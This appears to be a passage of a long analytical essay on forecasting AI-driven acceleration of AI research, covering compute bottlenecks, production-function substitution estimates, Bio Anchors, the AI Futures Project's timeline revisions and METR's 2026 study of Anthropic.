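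METR got a similar result from the NanoGPT speedrun. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve an already highly optimised record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. People working on the speedrun also spend most of their time on ideas that fail, so a low success rate isn't unique to AI.

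These tests show that the models of mid-2026 weren't yet producing major training insights on demand, but the tests are poor evidence about later models. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for one of its own models and put GPT-5.6 Sol's base model in the same range. That is well above the 0.76 at which OpenAI's mathematics results began. A similar test of mathematical ability on a model at 0.82 might have been just as misleading about later models. But nobody has shown that training research has such a threshold, or that it would fall near the same loss.

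### Jumps that change the rate

A modeller can treat jumps as a rate if many have occurred and the process that produces them stays the same. Small improvements to training code meet both conditions. A modeller can in principle do the same for rare breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, but the range for the rate would be very wide. Jumps that come from stored-up research or unused chips are different because someone inside the company may be able to estimate how much has built up, while outsiders see only the sudden result.

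None of these treatments works for an insight that changes how quickly later insights arrive, because the earlier record describes the old process, just as the 34 years of solved mathematics problems came from a time when people did the solving. A modeller can still work out the consequences of such an insight. With a first doubling of 12 months and a ratio of 1.1, ten doublings take 191 months, as before. If an insight after the sixth doubling lowers the ratio to 0.7, they take 127 months, and if it comes after the third, they take 71. The forecast now depends mostly on when the insight comes, which the model can't predict.

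The AI Futures Model only partly allows for sudden insights. Its simulations start with different parameter values, but each keeps them to the end, so none represents an insight that changes how AI research works partway through. Modellers could add such a change and give it a probability, which would probably make their ranges reflect the uncertainty better. But that probability would be a judgement about an event with no close precedent.

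## Can a bottleneck be measured before it binds?

Yudkowsky's list of things that would break up the curve also includes bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that limit the whole because they don't speed up with the rest. A bottleneck should be easier to forecast than an insight, because the slow step already exists and someone could in principle measure it. But a slow step has little effect on overall progress until the other steps are much faster, so it barely shows up in earlier data.

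Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Kwa's figures for research labour in METR's eight-parameter model, tenfold at 90% automation and a hundredfold at 99%, follow from this rule.

A forecast of nearly complete automation depends on the small part of the work that AI can't yet do. Suppose AI does everything in a researcher's 40-hour week except for 24 minutes. That is 1% of the week, so the researcher can now do a hundred weeks' work in one. If the remaining work takes 48 minutes, the figure is fifty. Nobody keeps time sheets accurate enough to tell these cases apart in advance. Progress so far doesn't help much either, because a company that has automated half its work goes twice as fast whether the part that will prove impossible to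 automate is 10% of the total or 0.1%.

The human part may also shrink as AI improves. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in the technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology reduces that share by 29%. To use this, a forecaster has to know μ and has to know that it will stay the same for the last few tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, found no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress. (Davidson and OpenAI's Pachocki are among the co-authors.)

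### Chips and researchers

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow part, but AI research is more flexible than that. A team that is short of chips can plan its experiments more carefully, or stop the unpromising ones early. Economists often describe this kind of partial replacement with a constant-elasticity production function:

*Y = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the computing power available for research, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ determines how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If it is 0, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If it is below 0, the available computing power sets a maximum pace that no amount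 of labour can exceed.

The table shows the pace of progress with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, starting from a pace of 1.

| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Suppose a company doubles its research labour and finds that progress speeds up by 38%, give or take 4 percentage points. Even this unusually precise measurement would be compatible with a ceiling of just over twice the original speed, or with no ceiling at all.

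Using average estimates of the returns to research, Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. The tenfold speed-up is possible under a ceiling of 32 but not under a ceiling of 4.

Past data also come from conditions unlike those of a software intelligence explosion, in which labour would multiply while the stock of chips stayed fixed. No AI company has yet been in that position. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates which suggest that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If research chips grew at a similar rate, companies had slightly more chips per researcher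 each year.

Some modellers think ρ makes little difference to their forecasts. Kwa reports that the AI Futures Model's median for ρ is −0.15, but he sets it to 0 because the ratio of labour to computing power changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over his forecast period. With equal weights, this shortcut is reasonable when the ratio changes by a factor of 10, since the pace is 3.2 with ρ at 0 and 2.9 with ρ at −0.15. When the ratio changes by a factor of 100, the figures are 10 and 6.8, so the shortcut overstates the pace by almost half.

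### Davidson on the estimates from industry

Without good data on AI research, people have borrowed estimates from ordinary industry. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights, that would cap software progress at about six times its present pace. Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives economic estimates from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace. Davidson thinks nearly all of these estimates are too low for AI.

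He argues that research needs experiments rather than computing power as such, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Researchers might also learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments, which has no clear equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Fast-thinking AI researchers might take only weeks to find ways of working that use fewer chips, whereas factories reorganise slowly.

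Davidson also doubts that factory data can support such a long extrapolation. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of smarter or faster ones.

These seem like good reasons not to trust the industrial estimates, but they don't give a value for AI. Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He bases this largely on his judgment, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible. He therefore has to infer ρ from a guess about the ceiling, when the hope was to measure ρ and calculate the ceiling from it.

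He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite any shortage of computing power. He expects such a shortage to matter mainly in the later stages.

The main counter-argument is that experiments have to grow with the models. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much computing power as a company's largest training run, and the company has enough for 100 of them. If software efficiency doubles, the old experiments need half as much computing power. But the company's largest model also doubles in effective compute, and so does an experiment at 1% of that scale, so the company can still run only 100. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a key crux is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. A small experiment would understate the value of the transformer,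 for example, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and he thinks it hasn't. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than before. This is decent evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence against a milder version, because the number of experiments at each leading company may matter more than the world total.

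### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power can replace researchers, using data from AI companies. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one year between 2014 and 2024 at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

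They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative, but not if σ is above 1.

When Whitfill and Wu treated raw computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means labour can readily replace chips. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

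A simplified example shows how the same spending can give both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper, the largest training runs use a hundred times as much of it, and companies spend a growing share of their research budgets on chips. An experiment at 1% of the largest scale then costs ten times as much as before. If computing power is the input, it looks like a good replacement for labour, because companies switched heavily to it as it got cheaper. But if the input is experiments, companies kept paying for them even as they got more expensive, which makes them look like something companies can't do without.

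Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the two versions. The data for the first are better, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

Neither version has much good data behind it. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this essentially assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for a calculation about those experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power and final training runs took 10%. The two figures probably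 define experiments differently. An error in the assumed ratio could bias the result, but only if the ratio was off by a different factor in different years.

The finding that labour can replace chips is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. But when they calculated the price of computing power differently, the first version's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, that would mean a ceiling of roughly 300.

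Even without a ceiling, a shortage of chips can stop progress from accelerating. If ρ is 0, extra labour counts only in proportion to its share of research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research, and so divides the returns to research, *r*, by three. The central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI then fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The doubling ratio for research speed rises from between about 0.7 and 0.9 to between 1.5 and 2.8, so this assumption about chips turns an accelerating takeoff into one that slows down.

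### Creating a shortage on purpose

Ho and Whitfill conclude that people have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes.

This could reveal a bottleneck before it binds. In the production function, a team with a hundredth of the usual chips has the same ratio of labour to chips as a company with a hundred times the usual labour. With equal weights, the team's pace would fall to 10% of normal if ρ is 0, to 6% if ρ is −0.2 and to 2% if ρ is −1. Those differences are far easier to detect than the one between 1.41 and 1.33.

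Such an experiment could also test the assumption of equal weights. For a team with a tenth of its usual chips, the production function with equal weights gives a pace of 18–32% of normal for the values of ρ in the table. If a real team kept 60% of its usual pace, that would suggest that equal weights exaggerate the importance of chips.

Experiments like this would still leave gaps. People working with few chips can't show what a much more capable AI would do with equally few. Ho and Whitfill point out that finding out whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which only a few organisations can afford. Those organisations could also publish more about their spending, as Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI models for research.

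### Training time, data and the outside world

Training time, like computing power, could be a bottleneck. A large training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI needed one, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the AI researchers worked. Companies might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either approach can go. A limit on the number of generations also doesn't limit how much each one improves. Four generations would increase capability 16-fold in a year if each doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each multiplied it by ten.

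Data may become scarce as well. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this limit by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. An AI can also generate data for AI research by changing some training code and measuring the result, but in biology it might have to wait for cells to grow.

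Slow real-world testing might therefore barely hold back the loop in which AI improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help with AI research from broader ones that matter to the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate while the broader ones lag. A forecaster who used medicine or manufacturing to judge whether a takeoff had begun could miss it.

New chips take longer still, because companies have to build factories and data centres. In a takeoff lasting a few months, AI companies would mostly have to use chips that already existed or were about to arrive.

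### Limits of known and unknown size

Bottlenecks can make forecasting easier when their physical size is roughly known, as with the supply of chips over the next few months. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, gives an example. Earlier GPT models had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before. Continuing that trend with GPT-5 would have required at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 AI chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, probably for about three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments. Someone who knew these figures could have predicted that GPT-5 would break the trend, and OpenAI did use less computing power to pretrain it than it had for GPT-4.5.

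The same person might have wrongly predicted that AI progress would stall, because a known limit gives an upper bound only on what depends on it. Researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute, including reasoning training, so the shortage of chips limited the model's size much more than its capability.

Some software limits are also easy to calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already achieves half of the chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. They expect AI to improve some parts of training much more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that stalls once the other parts use most of the computing power. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, overall efficiency doesn't quite double. A forecaster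 who knew how much computing power each part used could predict the stall, but one who saw only the overall figures might expect the spurt to continue.

If a known bottleneck is tight enough, a model can leave out almost everything else. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power for experiments is the only input that matters for algorithmic progress. Forecasting progress then requires forecasting the supply of computing power, how much it helps, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the assumption is right, automating researchers' labour would make little difference, so the forecast doesn't depend on how clever the AI researchers will be. The model would fail badly, though, if they found a way to do without large experiments.

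The bottlenecks that matter most in the debate are of unknown size, including the last tasks that AI can't do, the smallest experiment that gives reliable results, and the value of ρ itself. A forecast can therefore be wrong in either direction, and the errors can arrive suddenly. Suppose ρ is −1 and a company has a hundred times its original labour, so that progress is stuck just below its ceiling of 2. If researchers then learn to get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, the company can run ten times as many, and the pace of progress jumps about ninefold, from 2 to 18. With a ρ of 0, the same discovery would only raise the pace about threefold. When someone removes a tight bottleneck, a lot of labour that it held back can become useful all at once, which is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by bottlenecks followed by bonanzas.

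His scepticism is much less convincing for the start of a takeoff. Doubling labour raises the pace by between 33% and 41% for every value of ρ in the table, so a forecaster can roughly predict the effect of the first doubling without knowing ρ. For the same reason, METR's finding of no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the coming year is compatible with all of those values. With a hundred times the labour, the pace could be anywhere from 2 to 10 times the original, depending on ρ. Known limits give modellers upper bounds on the number of chips or the size of a training run, but turning these into an upper bound on AI capability requires knowing how far better ideas can replace more computing power, which nobody has measured well.

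## How have model-based forecasts fared so far?

Bio Anchors, the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, relied on a guess about how quickly better ideas would reduce the need for computing power, and that guess was much too low. Ajeya Cotra wrote the forecast in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It is called Bio Anchors because it starts from biology.

Cotra assumed that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second. Training a machine would then take about 10^24 operations if it needed as much computation as a brain does in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds, and about 10^41 if it needed as much as the whole evolution of animal brains. Cotra put most of her probability between these extremes, based on estimates of how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need. She then projected companies' spending, chip prices and the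 progress of algorithms to estimate when someone could afford the training run. Her median for "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was around 2050.

Bio Anchors was right about what would drive progress. Cotra based her 2020 forecast on the assumption that training larger neural networks on more chips could get close to general intelligence, which many researchers doubted at the time. Her date of 2050 came out late mainly because she expected the computation needed for a given level of performance to halve only every two to three years. At that rate, software efficiency takes 20 to 30 years to improve a thousandfold, compared with just over four years at the fivefold annual gain that Kwa later assumed in his eight-parameter model. She also left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It is too early to tell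 whether the 2050 date is right, but in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

Yudkowsky had already objected in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the brain's use of computation is a very poor guide to how much a machine needs, because engineers and evolution arrive at such different designs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected human-level machines around 2010. Yudkowsky also thought it pointless to estimate how much computing power AGI would need with the methods of 2020, since its eventual builders would use other methods. He was suspicious of the answer of 30 years because AI forecasts have tended to give that figure no matter when people made them. He declined to give his own date but admitted that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050.

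He was right about the direction of the error and the importance of better methods, but it is less clear that the whole approach was hopeless. Much of the error goes away if one keeps the framework and assumes faster algorithmic progress. Similarly, newer inputs moved Davidson's 2023 forecast about ten years earlier without any change to his equations. Some evidence for faster progress was available in 2020, when OpenAI researchers estimated that the computation needed for one image-recognition task was halving every 16 months. At that rate a thousandfold gain would take 13 years, but Cotra expected slower progress on broader abilities. So the main mistake seems to have been a wrong parameter, although the right one would have been a bold choice in 2020.

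### Four revisions in nineteen months

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often, so its record is much more detailed. That record is easy to misread because the forecasters disagree with one another and the milestone they predict changes from one update to the next.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, depicted superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Its writers considered this plausible, but most of them expected it to take longer. Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time was 2028. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* that when the group published its new model in December 2025, he said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and his rough estimate was now around 2030. He also said the team's estimates were already later than 2027 when the scenario appeared.

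The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April model did. Most of this shift came from changes to the model, and little from new evidence about AI. A forecaster can reasonably fix a faulty equation, but if the fix moves the date by several years, the old forecast should have included at least that much uncertainty from the equations alone.

A few months later, the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mostly empirical reasons. METR had released a revised version of its time-horizon measurements, and new models were still on the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to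 one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change is a judgement about the threshold, and at a steady four months per doubling, it alone makes the date about six months earlier.

By August the forecasters were unhappy relying on time horizons, since nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They added two other ways to estimate its arrival, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple version of the uplift method using Kokotajlo's guesses. He guessed that AI was doubling programmers' speed, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift, and that the amount by which uplift exceeded 1 doubled every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four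 and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The result of the simple calculation depends heavily on a rough starting value. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, but it thought the study was biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 and the rest of Kokotajlo's guesses were right, the Automated Coder would arrive about a year later, in the spring of 2029. The staff surveys also suggested a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to correct for an unusually strong model and partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

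All three methods gave similar dates when Halstead used them, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. His median for the Automated Coder was January 2029. The table shows the others' medians and includes the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
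|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 | (later than his Automated Coder date) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In November, everyone in the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

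This was a much bigger change for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. In August Lifland had put the chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 at about 10%, and in the model the Superhuman AI Researcher comes later. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so his new forecast is well within his old range.

### How AI 2027 scored

None of the milestones in the table has arrived, so nobody can score those dates. AI 2027 also made many smaller predictions about 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares them with what happened and expresses each result as a pace. A pace of 65% means that progress that took 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

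In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. That figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, the range they preferred, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July new data had raised the preliminary estimate to 75%, and in August they estimated 70–90%.

The individual results were very uneven. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The coding time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times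 as fast as in the forecasters' published curve, which contained an error. The forecast's accuracy on perhaps its most important measure therefore depends on whether the results are compared with the model run or the published curve.

The uplift to AI research was also behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate for the start of 2025, which left their end-of-year estimate about where the scenario had begun.

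At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario's record is fairly good for such a detailed forecast, since first-year progress about a third slower than predicted is a modest error by the standards of AI forecasting. But this record mostly covers the period before AI was doing much of the research, when extending existing trends would also have worked tolerably well.

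### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The forecasters changed their minds in November mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and they interviewed about 15 people. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is why most of the key evidence is missing from the public version.

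The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and it shows a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR combined this with evidence it couldn't publish and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

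Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's early models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

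The result also depends on models that outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

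Finding the cause of the acceleration is harder than measuring it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and not yet contributing much on its own.

The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait all week for an experiment to finish.

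METR has little confidence in its finding that there will be no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, because its view of the possible limits on algorithms, data and computing power changed several times as it learned more.

The overall estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR's team still disagreed about how to weigh these considerations.

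Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that an account of what was driving the speedup would help others go faster. That is a fair concern, but modellers need roughly the same information that would help a competitor. Outsiders now have an estimate of the speed but lack most of the evidence on why it changed, and the explanation matters more for forecasting what comes next.

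### A result that the model gave less than 4%

To compare the study with their model, Lifland and colleagues had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused. They put AI's contribution at a 1.7-times speedup (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). Their August model was less than three months old, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They also calculated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although most other measures had been trailing it.

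Making research as a whole 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By the figures Kwa used, software accounts for about 63% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute, and chips account for the rest. If the growth from chips hasn't accelerated, software has to improve about 2.1 times as fast for the total to grow 1.7 times as fast. In the production function with equal weights for labour and computing power, that takes about 4.5 times the research labour if ρ is 0 and about 7 times if ρ is −0.5. If ρ is −1, no amount of labour is enough, because software can't improve more than twice as fast. So the surprise might also be evidence about bottlenecks, if the 1.7 is right and if points on a benchmark index track effective compute reasonably well.

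The forecasters then left the model's parameter ranges unchanged but kept only the simulated runs in which AI is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027.

The date is this early because, in the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a typical human researcher in September 2026. Little improvement remained before AI could take over the research, and the automation achieved so far was speeding up that improvement. Nobody had measured this level of taste in Anthropic's models. It is an inference from the acceleration, because high taste is one of the main ways a run can produce so much of it. It fits a little awkwardly with what people at Anthropic told METR, which was that AI was still mostly an assistant there, although a typical researcher's judgement may not be very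 useful without the best researchers to direct it.

Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, which moved the forecast later. Together, the two requirements mean that AI's extra contribution rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every three and a third months. In most of the runs selected on the November figure alone, the contribution had grown even faster, and adding the May figure removes those runs. A filtered forecast therefore depends a lot on the recent past as well as the present, and the May estimate is no more certain than the November one.

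Several simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gave July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on how the forecasters handled uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the growing share of research tasks that Anthropic says it has automated gave late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of AI's help gave mid-2028. The last two methods don't account for automation speeding up further automation, and self-reports may exaggerate how much AI helps. The methods also share much of their evidence from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it would be with data from several companies.

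The group has reached no strong conclusion about what went wrong. It considered changing the parameters and the model itself, but called its analysis highly preliminary. One of its leading explanations is that AI with coding ability close to an Automated Coder's speeds up research more than the model allows. If so, the December 2025 revision may have overcorrected when it lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding.

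People without elaborate models were also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, because people at the companies had been describing something similar for months.

Anthropic may already have had some of the relevant evidence internally when the forecasters published their August update. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its main study, finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A forecasting model fitted to public data would not have reflected that, even if its equations were perfect.

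### Sixteen minutes of real work

On 21 November the writer Ramez Naam published *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that the forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but real research is messier. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how often their AI succeeds at work their own staff give it.

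Naam calculates that AI at OpenAI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upward because some failures may come from ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks or broken tools. At Google, the length is about nine minutes. Early in 2026, METR estimated from its benchmark that Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks at the same success rate, and people have used the general capability index to extrapolate well beyond that for newer models. Naam finds that these extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high.

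Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, while someone who knows the code well might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

Exponential growth closes even large gaps like these fairly quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at Kokotajlo's early-2026 estimate of four months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the real-world figure is also growing more slowly. He finds that between June and October OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose far less than either AI 2027 or the METR trend implied. If each doubling takes eight months, five doublings take more than three years, and the gap keeps widening in the meantime.

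Four months is a short time over which to estimate a growth rate, and the tasks may have changed in that time. People tend to give a model vaguer and harder work as they come to trust it, which would hold down its success rate at a given task length even if the model was improving quickly. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous and impossible tasks might correct for part of this, but it can't correct for all of it.

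His evidence also contradicts METR's less than it first appears to, because an assistant can save a lot of time without being reliable. Suppose AI succeeds at half of a researcher's two-hour tasks, and explaining each task and checking the result takes 15 minutes. The researcher then spends an average of 75 minutes per task (15 minutes plus half of two hours) and works 1.6 times as fast, even though the AI's success rate is well below 80%. AI that does short tasks well and long ones unreliably could therefore have produced much of the acceleration that METR saw.

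This is a more serious problem for forecasts of what happens next, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has no person to redo the half of its work that fails. If real-world reliability is growing as slowly as Naam thinks, AI could speed up human researchers for years before it could replace them. Inferring the replacement date from the size of the speedup would then give a date that was much too early.

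Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. He thinks much of the acceleration visible in public data was the company catching up with the frontier, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a lot of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also spend money on other things. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't settle AI's share, and METR's 80% is a guess based partly on evidence that outsiders can't check.

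### Wrong numbers, wrong equations or bad luck

The result that the model failed to predict is itself an uncertain estimate, which greatly limits what we can conclude from it. If AI's share is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4 for the part due to AI. At the bottom of that range, AI would be contributing no more in November than the forecasters thought it had in May, and there would be little to explain. The figure of 1.4 from all developers' models gives about 1.3. Better measurement could therefore shrink the gap between forecast and result, though METR had seen far more evidence than it could publish and still settled on about 2.

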